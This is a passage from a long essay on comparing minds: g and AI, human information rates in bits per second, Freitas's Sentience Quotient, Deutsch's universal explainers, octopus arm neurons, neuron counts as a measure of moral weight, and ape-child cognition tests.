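The psychologist Steven Pinker drew a similar limit in 2022. He had defended both IQ and g, and had also called the idea of a superintelligent machine incoherent. The writer Sarah Constantin asked whether g might measure something that would still make sense well beyond the human maximum. Pinker replied that g is useful for studying individual differences but "completely irrelevant to AI", since it measures differences among humans within their narrow range. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the full reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. In it, Pinker compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars, or to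 the total score in a pentathlon. Cars with powerful engines may also have better suspension, but that doesn't explain how an engine works or how to build a supervehicle. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on the parts of an IQ test, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

Shalizi worked through the car comparison by taking ten measurements of many car models, from price to turning radius, and extracting the leading factor. It correlated positively with everything except fuel economy, and was essentially the car's size. This factor summarizes the differences among cars well, but it isn't a sensible scale for ranking a car against a helicopter.

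Pinker's best example is the digit strings, because it shows that abilities correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. In people, memory for digits correlates with vocabulary and reasoning, so a tester can use it as a small clue to both. In a 1970s program it came with neither, so the same score meant something different. This is a strong reason not to give a machine a human IQ test and read the result as its g. Machines or other animals could still have a general factor of their own, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reports one among language models that accounts for 66 percent of the variance. But finding such a factor requires comparing those machines or animals with one another, rather than assuming that the human factor applies to them.

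## How far speed alone can measure a mind

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it doesn't apply to a fly or a machine. Speed might, because we can count bits per second for a typist, an insect or a computer chip. A bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If minds differed only in how fast they worked, we could rank them all by bits per second.

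### Ten bits per second

The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. A skilled typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the mathematician Claude Shannon's work in 1951 put the information in each character at only about one bit. That gives

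2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it leaves the text unchanged.

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so slow fingers are not the explanation. Blindfolded speedcubing separates taking in information from moving. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied a scrambled cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold and solving it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes (4.9 bits per second), and another memorised the order of a shuffled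 pack of cards in under 13 seconds (17.7 bits per second).

The other tasks on Zheng and Meister's list range from about 5 bits per second, for choosing the right response to a signal, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech in 17 languages is measured at 39 and listening to English at 13. People normally listen about as fast as others speak, so the method of counting clearly affects the result. Zheng and Meister's overall figure of about 10 is right only to within a factor of five. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a commentary from a company that makes brain implants, Matt Angle puts the limit more cautiously at under 50.

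The senses carry information much faster. Each cone, a colour-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of them. Zheng and Meister round the total to a billion bits per second, divide it by 10 and call the result, 100 million, the "sifting number".

Output speed also depends on the equipment. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured how fast people could point at targets with a mouse and with Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface. They conveyed about 5 bits per second with the mouse and about 0.4 with Brainfingers.

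| Where someone measures | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1,600,000,000 |
| Optic nerve, at most | 100,000,000 |
| One neuron in the cortex | about 10 |
| Typing | 10 |
| Pointing with a mouse | about 5 |
| Pointing with Brainfingers | about 0.4 |

So a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as many bits per second as a typist. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so if each transmitted 10 bits per second and none repeated another, the internal traffic would be 10¹² bits per second. The speed of one human mind could then be a trillion bits per second measured inside the brain, a billion measured at its input, or ten measured at its output.

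The sifting number compares two figures that were calculated differently. The typist's figure leaves out everything predictable in English, but the eye's figure is one cone's rate multiplied by six million. Neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light, so this counts some information more than once. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. Even so, the optic nerve can carry ten million times as much information per second as the typist produces.

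### What the ten bits leave out

Many people feel that they see and think far more than this. Zheng and Meister reply that a scene seems sharp everywhere because we can look anywhere in it, though colour and detail fade a few degrees from the centre of gaze. They also doubt claims of photographic memory, because anyone who had it should be winning memory contests.

Unconscious processing is harder to dismiss. The brain may absorb a great deal that nobody can report. Zheng and Meister consider an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer about learning, but it doesn't cover control of the body. According to Case Western Reserve University's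 *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the estimate of ten bits leaves out the information used to carry out a choice. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a player has to place the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch, but only the choice of turn counts towards the ten bits. Speech similarly relies on information outside the words, since a few words can convey a lot to someone who shares the speaker's language and history. Jiang adds that researchers still don't know whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain without reaching behaviour. The estimate is therefore good evidence about how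 fast people choose between alternatives that matter to a task, but much weaker evidence about how fast they think.

A total rate also doesn't show how a mind divides its work. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and output would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Such a mind would run at 10,000 bits per second, and so would a mind with a single train of thought 1,000 times as fast. The first could follow every conversation at a party, while the second could finish a long calculation in less time than it takes to say a sentence.

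### The Sentience Quotient

Robert Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article on what alien minds might be like, proposed a speed scale for every possible brain. His Sentience Quotient, or SQ, is

SQ = log₁₀(I / M),

where I is the rate at which the brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram. Freitas gives a human neuron a mass of 10⁻¹⁰ kg and a rate of 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. With the lower rate, I/M is 1,000 / 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹³, so the human SQ is +13.

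The scale runs from −70 to +50. The lowest value is for a brain as heavy as the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit, and the highest is a limit that Freitas bases on quantum mechanics. A Venus flytrap gets about +1, an Apple II home computer +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer about +9. All animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, fall within a few points of the human value.

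Dividing by mass removes the size of the brain from SQ, so a single human neuron in a dish scores +13, the same as the person it came from. SQ also leaves out the algorithm, so a computer that outputs random digits has the same SQ as an identical one that plays chess. Freitas described SQ as an upper limit on intellect and acknowledged that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid.

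The score also depends on what the calculation includes. In his earlier book *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) put a 70-kilogram person at 10¹² bits per second or more, which gives an SQ of about +10. For the flytrap, he used the behaviour of the whole plant, which counts two touches before it snaps shut and so processes about one bit per second. If we also measure a person by whole behaviour, 10 bits per second divided by 70 kilograms gives an SQ of about −1, which is lower than the flytrap's. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, notes a similar problem with instructions per second, a common measure of computer speed, because the same number can mean different things on machines with different instruction sets.

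### Deutsch's universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes an argument that would let us safely ignore differences in algorithm, at least between people and any artificial mind that can think as generally as they do. It starts from the universality of computation, the principle that one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, "provided it is given enough time and memory", as he writes in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, that all hardware limits on people therefore "boil down to speed and memory capacity". People can extend both, because whatever technology makes another mind faster could also speed up ours.

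The other half of the argument concerns ideas. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, just as pencil and paper have helped for centuries. If nothing could remove it, then part of the world has no explanation, and Deutsch compares that to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers" and that a mind could be superhuman only by thinking faster and with more working memory.

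The second half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that another mind could grasp an explanation that we never could. One reader in the thread adds that people can't check whether they are universal explainers, because they can't think of the things they can't think of. Another distinguishes computing from understanding, saying that in kindergarten they could have learned by rote to carry out each step of a piece of advanced physics without knowing what the steps were for. The same reader accepts that gradual additions to the brain itself might bring real understanding, which is close to what Deutsch has in mind.

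### When a better method beats a faster mind

The words "enough time" matter here. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that some differences in running time are so vast that we should treat them as differences in kind. They depend on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth like n² is manageable, but growth like 2ⁿ soon becomes unmanageable.

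Suppose a host has to seat 50 guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. A slow method is to try all 2⁵⁰ possible seatings. A quick method is to seat one guest, put that guest's enemies at the other table, put their enemies back at the first, and so on, starting again with an unseated guest whenever the chain runs out. If someone has to sit at both tables, no solution exists. The quick method takes roughly one step for each pair of guests, or about 50² steps.

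| Guests (n) | Quick method, n² steps | Slow method, 2ⁿ steps | Extra speed the slow method needs to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 10 times |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 450 billion times |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 320 trillion times |

At a million steps per second, the quick method seats 50 guests in 0.0025 seconds, while the slow one may need 36 years. Both hosts are universal in Deutsch's sense. Deutsch could fairly answer that someone can teach the slow host the quick method, but somebody has to discover it first, and that can also take too long. Aaronson gives the example of a computer that looks for a mathematical proof by trying every string of symbols. It will eventually find any proof that exists, but for a proof 1,000 bits long it would have to check up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which would take until long after the stars had burned out.

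Deutsch himself told Patel that some problems of finding the shortest route between cities would take us longer than the age of the universe. He counts this as a limit of speed. We can use the word that way, but then a mind has no single speed. The quick host is 450 billion times faster with 50 guests and ten times faster with ten, but with three guests the slow host is slightly faster, taking 8 steps to the quick host's 9.

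The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in a discussion under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, objects to Deutsch's further claim that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". By that reasoning, Häggström says, he could never lose at chess to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers. An anonymous commenter replied that Deutsch had claimed no such thing. That seems fair, because Deutsch's argument concerns what a mind could eventually understand. But for the same reason, we can't use it to predict which of two minds will do better in the time they have.

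### A very fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would take more than speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the weak kind speed superintelligence. To show the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

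At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours. If the dog still lived in the ordinary world, a ball in the air for two seconds would seem to stay up for 23 days. *Mind and Baud Rate* (Suber, 1989) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a mind's speed matters for intelligence only relative to its surroundings. A mind could run a hundred times slower without loss if the events that mattered to it slowed down as much. So the dog's world would have to speed up too, or the dog would spend most of the thousand years waiting.

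Even in a faster world, a sped-up dog would probably just have more dog thoughts. A hundred dogs that each live for ten years have a thousand years of experience between them, yet no group of dogs has worked out geometry. The comparison isn't exact, since one long-lived dog could build on its own memories, but nothing suggests that a dog's way of learning leads to geometry at any speed. Vinge allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result, but that would change its algorithm as well as its speed.

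Deutsch would largely agree about the dog. He told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect, but only if intricate changes to its neurons transferred the program of a human mind into it. But Vinge thought that a mind above ours could differ from ours as profoundly as ours does from a dog's, whereas Deutsch thinks that people have already made the only jump of that kind.

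## The octopus, its arms, and neuron counts as a measure of moral weight

Minds can differ in where their processing happens as well as in how fast it runs. Most of a person's neurons are in the skull. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a chicken, and most of them are in its arms.

*Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* places three fifths of the octopus's neurons, about 300 million, in the arms. The central brain has only 45 to 50 million, and the rest are in the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* gives a slightly higher figure for the arms, about 350 million. Each arm has 200 to 300 suckers, which can taste as well as feel. A nerve cord runs down the arm and swells at the base of each sucker into a small cluster of neurons, which combines that sucker's sensations with control of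 the muscle around it.

Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the three parts. Even if all of them ran to the arms, there would be one fibre for every 10,000 arm neurons, so most of the detail about what happens in an arm has to stay in that arm.

### What an arm can do alone

When an octopus reaches for something, a bend travels along the arm towards the tip, and the arm unrolls in almost the same way every time. Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001), in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, studied arms whose connection to the brain had been cut. When they stimulated such an arm electrically or mechanically, it still unrolled in a movement almost identical to a normal reach.

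An octopus arm has no joints and can bend anywhere in any direction, so the brain would need an enormous amount of computation to specify every bend. Instead, the brain can set the speed of a reach and the angle at the base of the arm, which determines the reach's direction, and leave the rest to the arm's neurons.

Scientific American reported the result on the day it came out, under the headline *Octopus Arm Has a Mind of Its Own*, which overstates the finding. The experiment showed that a severed arm could carry out a movement, but the researchers triggered every reach themselves, so there was no evidence that the arm could choose one.

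### Steering and teaching one arm

Some zoologists doubted that an octopus's brain could keep track of its arms. Martin Wells argued that working out the position of one arm from so many sensors would take an exceptional computing mechanism, and he saw no evidence that octopuses had it. In people, different patches of the brain's surface control different parts of the body. Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues, in *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, found no clear map of this kind in the octopus's brain.

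Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, tested Wells's doubt with a transparent maze. To get food, an octopus had to push one arm up a central tube, out of the water, and into whichever of three compartments had a visual mark. The suckers could not taste the food through the air, so the animal had to steer by sight. Six of the seven octopuses learned the task, though none in fewer than 60 trials. When the researchers blacked out the maze, the trained animals did no better than chance. An arm has no eyes, so the brain or optic lobes must have guided it.

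That left open whether the brain also uses what the arm feels. Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information*, built Y-shaped mazes that hid both the arm and the food. In the first, both branches contained food, but a net blocked it on one side, so each octopus had to learn whether to go left or right. Five of six learned this, using fast, straight pushes. In the second maze, one branch was rough and the other smooth, and the correct texture could be on either side, so learning a direction didn't help. Five of another six octopuses learned to choose the correct texture. They felt their way in slowly, then either carried on or switched to the other branch.

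*Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an account from OIST, the Okinawa research institute where Tamar Gutnick worked, reports that trained octopuses could solve both kinds of maze with arms they had not used before. This was the best evidence for central learning, because if each arm had learned separately, a new arm would have had to start by guessing. Gutnick concluded that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms" rather than nine brains.

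Because these mazes were designed so that an octopus could solve them only by bringing information from the arm to the brain, they can't rule out that an arm also learns simpler things by itself. Control looks mixed when octopuses search more naturally. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* describes 117 trials in which octopuses felt for an item hidden under an opaque dome. In 88 of them, the octopus put a front arm in first, which suggests some central preference. It then often had three, four or five arms inside at once, added in what looked like a haphazard order, while the others held on to the outside.

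So an octopus does think with its arms if thinking includes turning "reach over there" into a long series of muscle contractions, or working out what hundreds of suckers are touching. In these experiments, though, the learning and the choice of goal took place in the central brain. The octopus's nervous system is also less decentralised than its reputation suggests. *Cephalopod Behavior* ranks the brains of octopuses and their relatives as the most centralised among invertebrates other than insects.

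Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, uses the octopus as an example of decentralised intelligence to argue that intelligence takes many forms. The location of the computation alone is weak support for that, because the same computation could in principle run in an arm or in a brain with enough nerve fibres leading to it. Location does make some practical difference, since an octopus can shed an arm that keeps moving for a long time and distracts a predator, which wouldn't work if every movement needed the brain.

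### Weighing interests by neurons

Some writers on ethics want to use neuron counts, which ignore where in the body the neurons are, to compare the *moral weight* of animals. Moral weight is how much a gain or loss to one creature should count relative to the same gain or loss to another. It differs from both intelligence and consciousness, which is having any experiences at all, such as pain. A creature has *moral status* if its interests matter for their own sake, and many philosophers think that being able to suffer is enough for moral status.

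The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested neuron counts as a very rough way to weigh animals' interests, and Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears have proposed them for economic analysis. *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the idea most fully. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by neuron count one person has the moral weight of about 390 chickens. People eat 69 billion chickens each year, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, which discusses MacAskill's proposal. By the same measure, those chickens together have the moral weight of about 177 million people.

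Shriver works through a choice between raising the welfare of ten people by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The people gain 10 × 2 = 20. The chickens gain

5,000 × 2 / 390 = 25.6

in human terms, so the chickens should come first. (The report itself arrives at 12.82, having forgotten to multiply by the two points, and therefore picks the people.)

There are good practical reasons to use neuron counts. Researchers can estimate them for almost any species. Economists tend to give animals no weight, but if a pig has any welfare, a rough positive number is probably closer to the truth than zero. The counts also roughly match most people's intuitive ranking of humans above chimpanzees, followed by dogs, chickens and fruit flies.

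Matching intuition is only limited support for neuron counts because, as Shriver points out, ranking animals by cuteness would match many intuitions too. Neuron counts also conflict with some intuitions. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so a strict count would give one elephant more moral weight than two humans.

### Does intelligence make suffering matter more?

One argument for using neuron counts is that more neurons mean more intelligence, and more intelligence means more moral weight. The first claim is roughly true at best. The amount of information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are, how quickly signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Rethink Priorities notes that bees, with relatively few neurons, can play and can recognise by one sense an object they know by another. A commenter on Shriver's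 forum summary replied that these other factors probably rise with neuron count, so the count would still be a useful predictor. That may be right for closely related animals, but it fits the octopus poorly. Hoffmann recounts that octopuses learn rather slowly in many laboratory tasks, yet some work out within minutes how to put out an aquarium's bright lights by squirting water at them.

The second step, from intelligence to moral weight, is weaker than the first. Hardly anyone thinks a child's toothache matters less than a professor's because the child would do worse on an intelligence test, and the same goes for people with cognitive impairments. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer later built on this to argue that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, whatever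 species they belong to. On this view, intelligence doesn't directly affect how much a given amount of suffering matters.

Intelligence could still either increase or reduce suffering. Someone who knows that a painful treatment will end in five minutes may bear it better than an animal that can't know this, but the same person may have dreaded the appointment for a week. A scale that always gives more weight to cleverer creatures would therefore sometimes give more weight to the one that suffers less.

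Death may be different from pain. Singer holds that a creature with plans for the future can lose more by dying than one that lives from moment to moment. Another commenter on Shriver's summary argued that people deserve more weight because they might prevent extinctions, including those of other species. Shriver answered that this affects which actions would do the most good, a question that comes after deciding how to count each creature. For example, a doctor may be worth rescuing first in an epidemic, even though the doctor's pain is no worse than anyone else's.

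An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also separates intelligence from moral worth. It notes that eugenicists a century ago wanted to sterilise people with low IQ scores, but that believing in general intelligence (g) doesn't logically imply that some people are worth more than others. Someone could accept everything psychologists have found about g and still think that everyone's suffering counts equally.

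### Do more neurons mean more feeling?

Neuron counts might matter apart from intelligence, if a brain with more neurons feels more. Evidence from people gives little support for this. Some studies have found thicker tissue in certain brain regions among people who are more sensitive to pain, but people with chronic pain more often show a loss of volume in regions associated with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with more than 90 percent accuracy. The program relied on a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less, so adding up the activity would have missed part of the signal.

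Shriver also imagines replacing one direct connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five additional neurons, each of which always sets off the next. The network responds to every input exactly as before, but a strict neuron count would give it 62.5 percent more moral weight. Defenders of neuron counts can reply that evolution and development remove useless neurons, so real brains contain few such chains. This reply is fair if neuron count is only a rough proxy, but anyone who makes it accepts that a neuron matters because of what it does.

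In the most interesting defence in the forum discussion, a commenter imagines two robots in a room, one that likes the light on and one that likes it off. The one that likes it off runs as 1,000 identical copies on separate servers, though it doesn't know this and reports no stronger feelings than the other. The commenter thinks we should turn the light off, because leaving it on would give a thousand minds an unpleasant experience instead of one. If brains spread the processing of suffering over many neurons in a similar way, a larger brain might contain more suffering than its owner can report.

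Brain scans can't refute this, since researchers check them against what people report. Shriver replies that unlikely possibilities with large consequences may also support the opposite conclusion. The analogy also holds only if the extra neurons run copies of the same experience, and many of them clearly don't. Most neurons in an octopus's arms, for example, deal with different suckers and different stretches of muscle.

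### Which of the octopus's neurons count?

The standard neuron counts for people and chickens cover the brain. For an octopus, we have to decide whether to count the neurons in the arms too, and that decision changes its moral weight a lot.

| Neurons counted | Number | Octopuses that weigh as much as one person | Chickens that weigh as much as one octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 million | 172 | 2.3 |
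| Without the arms, at 300 million | 200 million | 430 | 0.9 |
| Without the arms, at 350 million | 150 million | 573 | 0.7 |
| Central brain only | 50 million | 1,720 | 0.2 |

Measured by neuron count, an octopus has more moral weight than a chicken if the neurons in its arms are included, and less if they aren't. If the neurons in its optic lobes are also left out, it takes more than four octopuses to match one chicken.

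One reason to leave the arms' neurons out of the count is that, as Shriver observes, larger bodies need more neurons just for sensing and movement. But more neurons for more points on the body might make experience richer, which would favor counting at least some of them. Some economists count only cortical neurons in mammals, but that doesn't work for the octopus, which has no cortex.

An animal's moral weight depends on the formula as much as on which neurons are counted. According to the same forum discussion, Rethink Priorities' later estimates of how much welfare different animals can have roughly follow neuron count raised to the power of 0.188. On that curve, one person counts as much as three chickens, instead of the 390 we get if weight is proportional to neuron count. Including the arms also makes much less difference to the octopus's weight, with one person equal to 2.6 octopuses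 if we count every neuron and 4.1 if we count only the central brain. Another commenter warned against reading much into the fit. When people rated how much various animals mattered, their ratings followed total brain size about as well as neuron count, because the sample was small and the animals differed in nearly everything at once.

None of these rows helps settle whether octopuses feel pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* argues that molluscs, a group that includes octopuses, lack the neural architecture that pain requires. Other researchers disagree. If the paper is right, octopuses feel no pain that could be given moral weight, however many neurons they have.

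### Five dimensions of consciousness

Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed an alternative in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020). They give each species a profile instead of placing it on a scale from less to more conscious. The profile has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal perceives |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it distinguishes better from worse, and how many things it takes into account |
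| Unity | How far its experiences at one moment belong together |
| Temporality | How far its experiences connect over time |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world |

Perceptual richness itself differs between senses, so an octopus could score differently for touch and for sight.

The arms matter most to the question of whether an octopus's consciousness is unified. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* points out that an animal with low unity may house more than one consciousness. If each arm had its own experiences, we would have to ask how many subjects to count, rather than how much moral weight one octopus has. The maze experiments make that somewhat less likely, since information from any arm can reach the brain and guide the others. But the arms might share information without sharing experiences, and nobody has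 a test that can tell the two apart in an octopus.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose profiles for artificial systems too, but of awareness rather than consciousness. They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information to act towards a goal, and leave open whether the system feels anything. Their five provisional dimensions are awareness of space, time, the system's own physical state, its own processing and its possible actions. For each dimension, an evaluator would choose general abilities, such as finding a way around obstacles, and test each with several tasks suited to the particular machine. The paper also leaves open what to count as the system, because a test of one drone reveals little about a swarm. The same problem arises with an octopus, because a test of one arm may reveal little about the whole animal.

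The proposal is still a sketch. Its profiles for a delivery swarm, a farm gripper and a medical image classifier are hypothetical, and it doesn't specify the tests. It describes one experiment, with a robot swarm that moved boxes. The researchers varied the precision of the robots' information about a box's location, and whether the robots could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information on both dimensions was not the most efficient. So a system whose profile dominates another's may still do worse at a particular job.

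A high awareness profile would not by itself give a machine moral status, because the profile measures what the machine can do with information. An octopus's profile of consciousness is closer to the moral question, but its dimensions don't translate directly into moral weight. Suppose one animal distinguishes twenty grades of pain and another only three. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, whom Shriver cites, says the extra grades might extend the scale, so that the first animal's worst pain is worse than the second's, or they might divide the same range more finely, so that it is no worse.

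### When interests conflict

A profile has no total, so it might seem useless when someone has to choose. One of Shriver's readers wanted a spreadsheet in which government economists could look up a species and get a value for reducing its suffering. Shriver concedes that capacities such as recognising oneself in a mirror do not directly yield weights. Even if one animal ranked above another on all five dimensions, we wouldn't know whether sparing one of the first is worth more than sparing fifty of the second.

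This objection is correct about close cases, but many choices don't need an exact weight. The writer Scott Alexander calculated that a cow yields about 405,000 calories of meat and a chicken about 3,000, so it takes about 135 chickens to replace one cow. If only harm to the animals matters, beef is the better choice unless harm to one cow counts for more than the same harm to 135 chickens. Cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, and Alexander's deliberately generous estimate was that a cow has 20 times the moral weight of a chicken. People whose estimates of this ratio range from 1 to 100 can still agree about this choice, though the effect of cattle on the climate may change their overall verdict.

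The same approach works for the octopus. Suppose a charity can spare either 100 octopuses or a group of chickens from equally bad treatment. By the neuron counts in the table, 100 octopuses have the same moral weight as 227 chickens if all their neurons count, 91 if the arms are left out (at 300 million neurons per octopus), and 23 if only the central brain counts. A group of 1,000 chickens would outweigh the octopuses on all three counts, and a group of ten would outweigh them on none. With 150 chickens, the octopuses have more weight only if the arms are included. A single number for each octopus would also settle that case, but choosing the number would require deciding whether to include the arms.

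Shriver recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about particular capacities in one weighted score. That score would use more information than neuron counts alone, and an economist could use it in calculations. But it would also need a weight for each capacity, and these weights can't be derived from the biology. The charity with 150 chickens would therefore be better off comparing results under several sets of weights than relying on one.

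## Chimpanzees, orangutans and children on the same tests

Comparative psychologists give different species the same problems, which tests what they can do in a way that counting neurons does not. If species can be ranked on a single scale, those that do better on one kind of problem should usually do better on the others too. Apes and young children are good subjects for checking this because they have similar eyes and hands and can use much the same apparatus.

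### Sixteen tasks

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of why people can do so much that apes can't. The general intelligence hypothesis is that a brain three times as large remembers more, learns faster and plans further ahead on any kind of problem. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people have a special talent for communicating with others and learning from them, and acquire most of their other abilities that way. Under the first hypothesis, small children should lead apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Under the second, children at some age before school should be level with apes on physical problems but already well ahead on social ones.

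The team tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Each participant took the whole battery, which lasted three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks the experimenter sat behind a table and the participant chose a hiding place by poking a finger through a hole in a window. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

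| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Follow a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Follow it through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Follow it when its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Tell which amount is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Do so after more has been added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
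| Find it from a change in how things look | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Fetch it with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tell working tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social** | | | |
| Copy a solution someone demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understand a cue to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesture to ask for a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Fit the gesture to the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
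| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what someone failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent and orangutans 59. On the social tasks, children averaged 74 percent, chimpanzees 36 and orangutans 33. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicted this pattern.

Children were reliably ahead of chimpanzees on nine tasks, but chimpanzees were reliably ahead on three: following a reward to a new location, adding quantities and using a stick. So neither group dominates the other. Orangutans were not reliably ahead of either group on any task. If we ignore gaps that could be luck, children and chimpanzees both dominate orangutans on these tasks, and we need to weight the tasks only to rank children against chimpanzees.

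The tie on physical tasks depends on one of those weights. Each participant had one try at fetching the reward with a stick, and that try counts for a tenth of the physical average. On the other nine physical tasks, the children average 73 percent and the chimpanzees 68. Leaving out the stick task might be fair, since a toddler may fail it because of clumsy hands. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on the causal tasks that needed no tool. They suggested that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

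The tie also depends on age. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study in which Victoria Wobber and colleagues tested children, chimpanzees and bonobos aged two to four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but only the children improved with age. Either hypothesis can explain this, because children might pull ahead through a better all-round brain or through what other people teach them.

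### Were the tests fair to apes?

Frans de Waal, in his 2016 book *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?*, objected to the way researchers compare apes with children. A child sits near a parent and deals with a member of its own species, while an ape faces a member of another species through a barrier. Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. In earlier studies with similar social tasks, apes showed no sign of doing better with a partner of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes about new people and objects, and shyness didn't predict social scores for either children or apes.

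That is a good answer to the worry about nerves, but it is less convincing about familiarity with human gestures, which the children had been learning all their lives. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live with humans. The social tasks may therefore measure how well an animal gets on with humans as well as how well it understands minds. Chimpanzees do show social skill in other situations. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they direct information to group members who lack it, and they look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object is.

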